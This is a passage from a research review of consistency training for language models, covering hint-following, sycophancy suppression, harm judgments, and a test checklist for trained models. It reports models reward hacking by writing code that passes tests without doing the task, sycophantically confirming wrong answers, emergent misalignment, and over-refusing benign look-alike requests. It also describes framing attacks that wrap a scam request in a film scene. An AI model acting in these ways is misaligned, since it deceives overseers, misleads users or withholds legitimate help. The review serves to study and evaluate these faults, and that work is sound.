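A developer can also train the model to reduce the risk on the worst version instead of making the versions equal. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pursued this goal for questions about images in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*. In the two-version example, the worst-case risk is 0.5, so only improving the film scene reduces it. This goal doesn't reward making the multiple-choice version worse, but it doesn't penalize that either until the version's risk also reaches 0.5.

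Their practical method approximates the goal by slightly altering the prompt's internal representation during training and penalising changes in the response. It also scores a wrong answer differently from a badly formatted one. For one model, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points after GRPO and 0.1 after the full method. Training with five prompt templates alone cut the loss to 1.1 points, so varied wording accounts for much of the improvement.

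Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, give a bonus only when the answers to both versions are correct and agree. If the chances of a correct answer are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected reward is

½(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + λ*p*₁*p*₂,

which always rises when either chance rises. With chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the bonus pushes the weaker version with a strength of 0.9λ and the stronger one with 0.5λ, so most of the effort goes where it is needed. On mathematics and logic problems with images, the bonus raised one model's average score from 50.6 to 52.8 per cent. But a program could grade both versions, which were an image and a rotated copy. For the film scene, a fallible judge would have to decide when to pay the bonus.

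*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards responses to paraphrased questions for resembling one another, without using checked answers. On factual questions, a judge model rated 59 per cent of the trained model's answers correct, compared with 52 per cent after GRPO with a reward for matching the wording of reference answers. Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy when most answers are already right, but it makes errors more common when most are wrong.

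### Whether the versions deserve the same verdict

Some of the open versions used with AIR add a sympathetic motive. In one, a user says that a factory is polluting the town's water while corrupt officials cover it up, and asks for a fake official website that will cause a little panic. The motive is unverified, and the website could deceive people whatever the motive, so the right verdict stays the same. The story does change what a helpful reply should contain. The AIR-trained model declined to make the site and suggested collecting evidence, contacting journalists and consulting environmental lawyers.

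Other additions can change the verdict. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) criticise safety tests that ignore a query's context, because they can encourage models to refuse requests that are safe in that context. For example, an open version of the bank request might say that the employer had authorised a test of its own staff. If the system could verify this, pulling that version's reward towards an anchor that treats the request as fraud would teach the model to ignore permission.

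The moral dilemmas are less clear. In one, a scientist hears from an unreliable source that stressing optimistic, unverified projections would improve the chance of winning a grant. The AIR-trained model refused to submit "false or exaggerated projections", but a scientist could stress a hopeful projection while stating plainly that it is uncertain. Whether the act is deceptive could depend on small differences in how each version describes the projections, so a single answer key may not be correct for every version.

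Even a perfectly matched anchor is a different task from the other versions. Choosing the best reply from a list tests whether the model recognises harm, while writing the film scene tests whether it acts on that recognition. GPT-5.4 often failed to act on harm it could recognise, and AIR is designed to address that failure. If the model can't recognise the harm in the multiple-choice version, the anchor's reward is low, which makes it a weak target for the other versions until training corrects the problem.

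## Where the training misfires and what to check before relying on it

Consistency training teaches a model to respond less to the context around a request. This helps when the context is a film scene written around a working scam message, but it does harm when the context contains a fact that should change the verdict, or when the behaviour being made consistent was already wrong. Researchers have found signs of both problems, though mostly in tasks other than judging harm.

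### Whether models learn which hints to ignore

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Earlier tests of the four methods had used only hints that named a wrong answer, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every hint. Gupta and colleagues also tried hints that named the right answer.

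Their clearest comparison used questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, both before and after training. They asked each question twice, once with a correct hint and once with a hint naming another wrong answer. The table shows how often the models gave the hinted answer.

| Method | Gemma, correct hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, correct hint | Llama, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
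| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones under every method. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted in writing that all four methods would weaken correct hints, and all four did on both models. Of their 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions.

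The models had reason to learn to ignore the hints, because only 239 of the 1,213 in the training data were correct, about what random guessing would produce. They also had little basis for judging each hint, since hints of this kind give no reasons and the models did not know the answers to these questions. It would therefore be too strong to say that they lost good judgment. But ignoring hints becomes a problem when the people giving them usually know what they are talking about.

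Gupta and colleagues then tried to make BCT reduce the influence of wrong hints more than that of correct ones. One variant used the answer key to choose training targets. It kept the model's own answer if that was right, substituted the correct answer if the model was wrong but the hint was right, and dropped all other examples. Another variant chose targets as though each hint had a fixed chance of being correct. The researchers would have called the result selective if wrong hints lost at least 5 percentage points of influence and correct hints lost at most half as much as wrong ones.

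Neither variant came close to reducing only the use of wrong hints. Averaged over several positions in the prompt, ordinary BCT reduced Gemma's use of correct hints by 38 points and of wrong hints by 30. With the answer key, the reductions were 24 and 23 points, so the key mostly weakened the training. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced the influence of wrong hints.

A different kind of training may do better. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that trained models with reinforcement learning, giving them hints that were correct half the time and rewarding correct answers regardless of the hint. The trained models still benefited from correct hints.

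### Why the position of the framing matters

All the training hints came before the question, and much of the protection disappeared when the researchers tested hints elsewhere in the prompt. On Llama, ACT removed more than 92 per cent of the influence of wrong hints placed before the question, but only 7 per cent when they came at the end of the prompt. BCT removed 72 per cent when the hints came before the question, but when they came at the end, it made Llama follow them more often than the untrained model did.

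Rate matching on Llama held up best, removing 97 per cent of the influence of hints placed before the question and about 62 per cent for hints at the end. Its apparent robustness on Gemma came mainly from a tendency the model had developed to answer D, which looks like resistance to any hint for A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this, rate matching removed only 18 per cent of the influence of hints placed just after the options, compared with 36 per cent for BCT.

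Putting the training hints in four positions made BCT work at the end of the prompt on both models. On Llama, it also halved the effect at the front, and correct hints still lost too much influence.

Gupta and colleagues already knew that a few attention components carry a hint's influence to the answer. To explain the remaining errors, they reset those components to the values they would have had without the hint. This corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors, while resetting randomly chosen components corrected at most 12 per cent. The training had weakened the hints' influence through these components, but a hint that the training had not covered could still affect the answer through them.

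### From quiz hints to facts about harm

The same thing may happen to harm judgments, though this is inferred and has not been shown. An assistant trained to refuse the bank message inside film scenes might also start to ignore an employer's verified approval of a test on its own staff. But it might not, because approval, unlike a bare hint, is a reason to change the verdict.

A developer could test whether the training teaches a model to ignore all added text, including text that matters. After training the model on irrelevant framings, the developer would add either a new irrelevant framing or a fact that should change the verdict to the same requests, matching the two for length and position. If training had reduced the model's response to both by similar amounts, the model would have learned to ignore added text in general.

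The closest evidence from a test that gives models real information comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four small models questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user pushed back without evidence, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned that answer. If it was wrong, they showed the model a reference note and counted how often it corrected the answer. A good model would rarely abandon a right answer and would often correct a wrong one.

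Training models to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse replies, often made them less responsive to evidence too. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often when given a note. Training reduced unsupported changes in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. Some of those nine losses were only one to three points and appeared only when the user presented the evidence as their own opinion.

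Training on both kinds of example together improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations. Including verdict-changing edits in the data is therefore promising, but it doesn't guarantee that both behaviours will improve.

Models can show the same pattern without this training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares frontier and open-weight models and finds that those that seem less sycophantic also tend to revise their answers less when new information is correct. A low sycophancy score can therefore be a sign that a model tends not to change its answers, even when it should.

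*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) is closer to harm judgments. Its tests give a model a situation and a set of possible actions, then add a short update that changes which action is best but not which actions are available. For example, a model that has learned a rule against deleting a user's files might keep to it after learning something that makes deletion the right choice. All 12 models tested failed more often on such safety decisions than on common-sense ones, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. The test doesn't show that consistency training causes the problem, but a developer could check by running it before and after training.

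### When training reinforces a fault

Even a model that responds to the right facts can have a bad habit, and training it to agree with itself may strengthen that habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes an experiment on 108 models that Africa and Mani had deliberately given one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task
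- emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, like risky financial advice, leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects
- sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem
- a learned shortcut, which linked the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews to a good rating

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model wrote its own training answers, for example by choosing its most confident answer, revising a draft or keeping answers that agreed across formats. The table shows in how many runs the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

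| Fault | Less common after training, all methods | Change with BCT | Change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 runs | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 runs | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Learned shortcut | 86 of 173 runs | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 runs | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement reinforces whatever a model does consistently and weakens what it does erratically. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. Africa and Mani compared a smaller and a larger model's answers to the same prompts and found that they differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

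The large improvements from BCT and ACT may reflect a loss of general ability. After training, models averaged 25.7 per cent on MMLU with BCT and 28.2 per cent with ACT, when guessing gives 25 per cent. A model that can no longer answer ordinary questions may also be unable to cheat on a coding task. The study's ability scores need some caution, because two of its tables imply different MMLU averages for the other five methods, 52 and 33 per cent, over the same number of runs. Even so, the falls in misbehaviour need to be reproduced in models that still work before they can be considered a benefit.

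Ordinary safety training seems to protect against the increase in sycophancy. With the five methods in which models wrote their own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but did not rise in the versions already trained to follow instructions. This helps explain why Irpan and colleagues saw sycophancy fall. Their models usually gave sound answers to plain prompts, so the training targets were sound too.

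Results from smaller models may not predict what happens in larger ones. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each combination of model and method was run only once, so Africa and Mani call these results exploratory.

The study also includes StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful compliance. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly treats this as a warning, but a passage in the appendix has the scale backwards and calls the rise an improvement.

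Training can easily teach a model to ignore a relevant fact, as one of the wrappers shows. For BCT and ACT, each financial question had a second version in which the user also said they were willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training taught the model to answer as if they hadn't. This may be harmless when the question is about an emergency fund, which the user might need next week. But for long-term savings, appetite for risk is one of the main things an adviser needs to know.

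### How choosing the best answer can spread a fault

Several of these methods generate a few answers, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. This can spread a fault if answers with that fault score well.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and half a high one. The model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the low-scoring answers and 60 per cent of the high-scoring ones, so one answer drawn at random misbehaves 40 per cent of the time. Now draw two and keep the one with the higher score. Both will be low-scoring a quarter of the time, so the method keeps a high-scoring answer in the other three-quarters of cases. The misbehaviour rate among the kept answers is

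¾ · 60% + ¼ · 20% = 50%.

With *k* draws, the misbehaviour rate is 60% − 40% · (½)ᵏ, or 57.5 per cent for four draws, so more draws make the training data worse. If the two rates were swapped, choosing between two answers would instead lower misbehaviour from 40 to 30 per cent.

Africa and Mani prove more generally that if misbehaviour never becomes less common as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring answer can't reduce it, however many answers are drawn. A developer can check for this in advance by sampling some answers, sorting them by score and measuring misbehaviour in each band. For harm judgments, the danger is a judge that scores a scam message higher when it appears in a story.

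In their own experiments, however, selecting answers by score explained little of the effect. Most scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour. In one 70-billion-parameter model, reward hacking ranged from 47 to 56 per cent across the score bands, so choosing by score could have changed the rate in the training data by at most 9 points. In a smaller model that scored its own answers, training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking by 22 points, while choosing from eight produced no reduction.

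Training models on their own most likely answers, without scoring them, also made reward hacking and emergent misalignment less common in most runs. It had almost no effect on sycophancy on average, while several of the scoring and revision methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that the change in the overall style and content of the training answers matters more than which of those answers are selected, though they can't yet fully explain the cause.

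### The case for training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency. Their best argument is that training on one answer at a time can't penalise faults that appear only when someone compares two answers, such as refusing the blunt bank request but writing the same message into a film scene.

They also argue that recognising a conflict between two answers is easier than writing the correct answer to both. One general procedure could then replace separate fixes for sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase and contradictory factual claims. They hope that models would also learn to respect relationships that weren't covered in training, much as models trained on some instructions learn to follow others.

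Their framework does not require every answer to stay the same. Like metamorphic testing, it also allows rules under which the answer should change. For a change *g* to the input, the rule may be

f(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(f(*x*)),

where *g*′ is the change that ought to follow in the output. If *g* adds "never" to the request for a message telling customers to send their password, *g*′ turns a refusal into an answer. Pres and colleagues mention safety explicitly as a case where behaviour should be stable within a class of requests and differ between classes.

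Africa and Mani's best reply is that agreement alone doesn't show whether a habit is good or bad, and that the training's effect varied with the fault, the method and the model's size. Pres and colleagues accept part of this. They cite the finding on sycophancy, say that models should not be perfectly consistent, and warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful. They recommend combining consistency with a separate reward for good answers, or limiting how much training can change the model.

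The two positions are compatible, but a rule about how verdicts relate still needs to be paired with a checked verdict, because a model can satisfy a rule that two verdicts must differ by getting both wrong. The failure of BCT with the answer key also shows that writing down the right rule doesn't ensure that the model learns it. The argument for consistency therefore supports including it in training, and Africa and Mani's results are a reason to test the model again afterwards.

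### What to test before accepting a trained model

Before training begins, a developer should choose the tests and the largest acceptable loss on each. Gupta and colleagues knew these methods well and still got about half their predictions wrong, so a bad result would be easy to explain away afterward. The developer should run the same tests on the model before and after training.

| Check | Example | Sign of trouble |
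|---|---|---|
| Unseen reframings | The bank request as a question, if training used only commands and stories | Many more flips than with familiar framings |
| New positions | The film framing after the request instead of before it | The verdict depends on where the framing appears |
| Verdict-changing edits | A message telling customers never to share a password | The verdict stays the same |
| Benign look-alikes | A film scene about bank fraud that needs no working message | The assistant refuses |
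| General ability | Science and mathematics questions | Accuracy falls |
| A second judge | The same replies, scored by a different model and partly by people | The improvement shrinks or disappears |
| Prompts that do not look like tests | Requests with the typos and stray details of real conversations | More harmful answers than in the test set |

A test on "unseen" prompts has to include new kinds of framing, so a developer has to keep whole families of framings out of the training data. When Han and colleagues tested OPCT on their fixed set of attacks, the 100 harmful requests were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training requests and used the same wrapped format. That test measures whether the training carries over to new subjects rather than new framings. Changes in grammar are one family to hold out. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that several models that seemed safe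 gave harmful answers much more readily when a command was rephrased as another type of sentence.

A tester who moves text to a new position should keep the speaker the same, since a change of speaker can rightly change the verdict. The tester can move a user's framing within a message or to another of that user's messages.

Edits that change the verdict should use the same base requests as the reframings. Otherwise, a difference between the two results may only mean that one set was harder. About half the edits should turn a request the model should refuse into one it should answer, and the others should do the reverse, so that a model can't pass just by being cautious or permissive.

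Tests on benign look-alikes need larger samples than most studies have used. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had virtually no impact on refusals of harmless requests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered seven fewer of the 86 XSTest prompts after ACT. Eighty-six prompts are too few to establish a serious loss or rule one out.

Tests of general ability should use different questions from those used in training. BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy by no more than 5 points on Gupta and colleagues' own test set, but on a separate MMLU test Gemma scored 51.2 per cent with BCT and 59.6 per cent without it.

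A second judge protects against misread answers as well as bias. Gupta and colleagues at first took each model's answer from the first piece of text it produced. For one trained version of Llama, that answer differed from the full written answer on about a fifth of the prompts. This made BCT appear to increase Llama's susceptibility to unfamiliar hints, but the effect disappeared when they read the full answers.

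Realistic prompts matter because models can refuse more when a request looks like a test, and because, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports, common interventions can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A developer can base these prompts on real conversations, with personal details removed, and pair each one with a standard test prompt that asks for the same thing.

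All of these tests should be run on the exact version that the public will use. Gupta and colleagues trained small sets of added weights, and merging these into the main model at lower numerical precision changed the results by more than their chosen tolerance in 48 of 51 cases. The tests should also be repeated after further training. After 125 steps of training on harmless instructions, every trained model followed hints more often than before, although the untrained model did too.

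### Reading two results together

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 500 requests in several wordings, and on 500 pairs in which an edit reverses the right verdict. These results are invented:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% (100 requests) | 4% (20 requests) |
| Correct response to verdict-changing edits | 85% (425 pairs) | 60% (300 pairs) |

The assistant flips on 80 fewer requests but gives a wrong verdict in 125 more pairs. The flip rate doesn't capture the increase in wrong verdicts because it includes only versions that deserve the same verdict. On that measure alone, the assistant looks five times as reliable.

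Whether the training has reduced the total number of failures depends on what people ask. Let *w* be the share of cases in which the added or altered text changes a relevant fact. If every flip and every wrongly judged pair counts as one failure, the failure rates are

before: 20(1 − *w*) + 15*w*

after: 4(1 − *w*) + 40*w*.

The failure rates are equal when *w* is 16/41, or about 39 per cent, and the trained model fails less often when *w* is lower. But the failures may not be equally serious. If missing a relevant fact is five times as harmful as a flip, the trained model is better only when *w* is below about 11 per cent.

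The developer also needs to know what the model does with the 200 pairs it now gets wrong. If it refuses both versions, it is withholding warnings from bank customers, and if it answers both, it is writing scam messages. Refusing both might be tolerable in a filter that guards against a very dangerous weapon, but answering both would not be tolerable anywhere. Group accuracy has to be reported with both figures, because a stable verdict can still be wrong.

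This training is not selective by a standard like Gupta and colleagues'. It lowered the flip rate by 16 points, but it also lowered correct responses to edits by 25 points, when that loss should have been no more than 8 points, half the improvement in the flip rate. The developer should reject this version, add more verdict-changing edits to the training data and test the next version on pairs left out of its training data.

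The number of pairs determines how small a loss the test can detect. With 500 pairs, the uncertainty on the 25-point fall is about 5 points in either direction, and with 50 pairs it is about 17. A developer who wants to rule out a loss of more than a few points will need well over 500 pairs, and someone has to check each pair and decide the right verdict.
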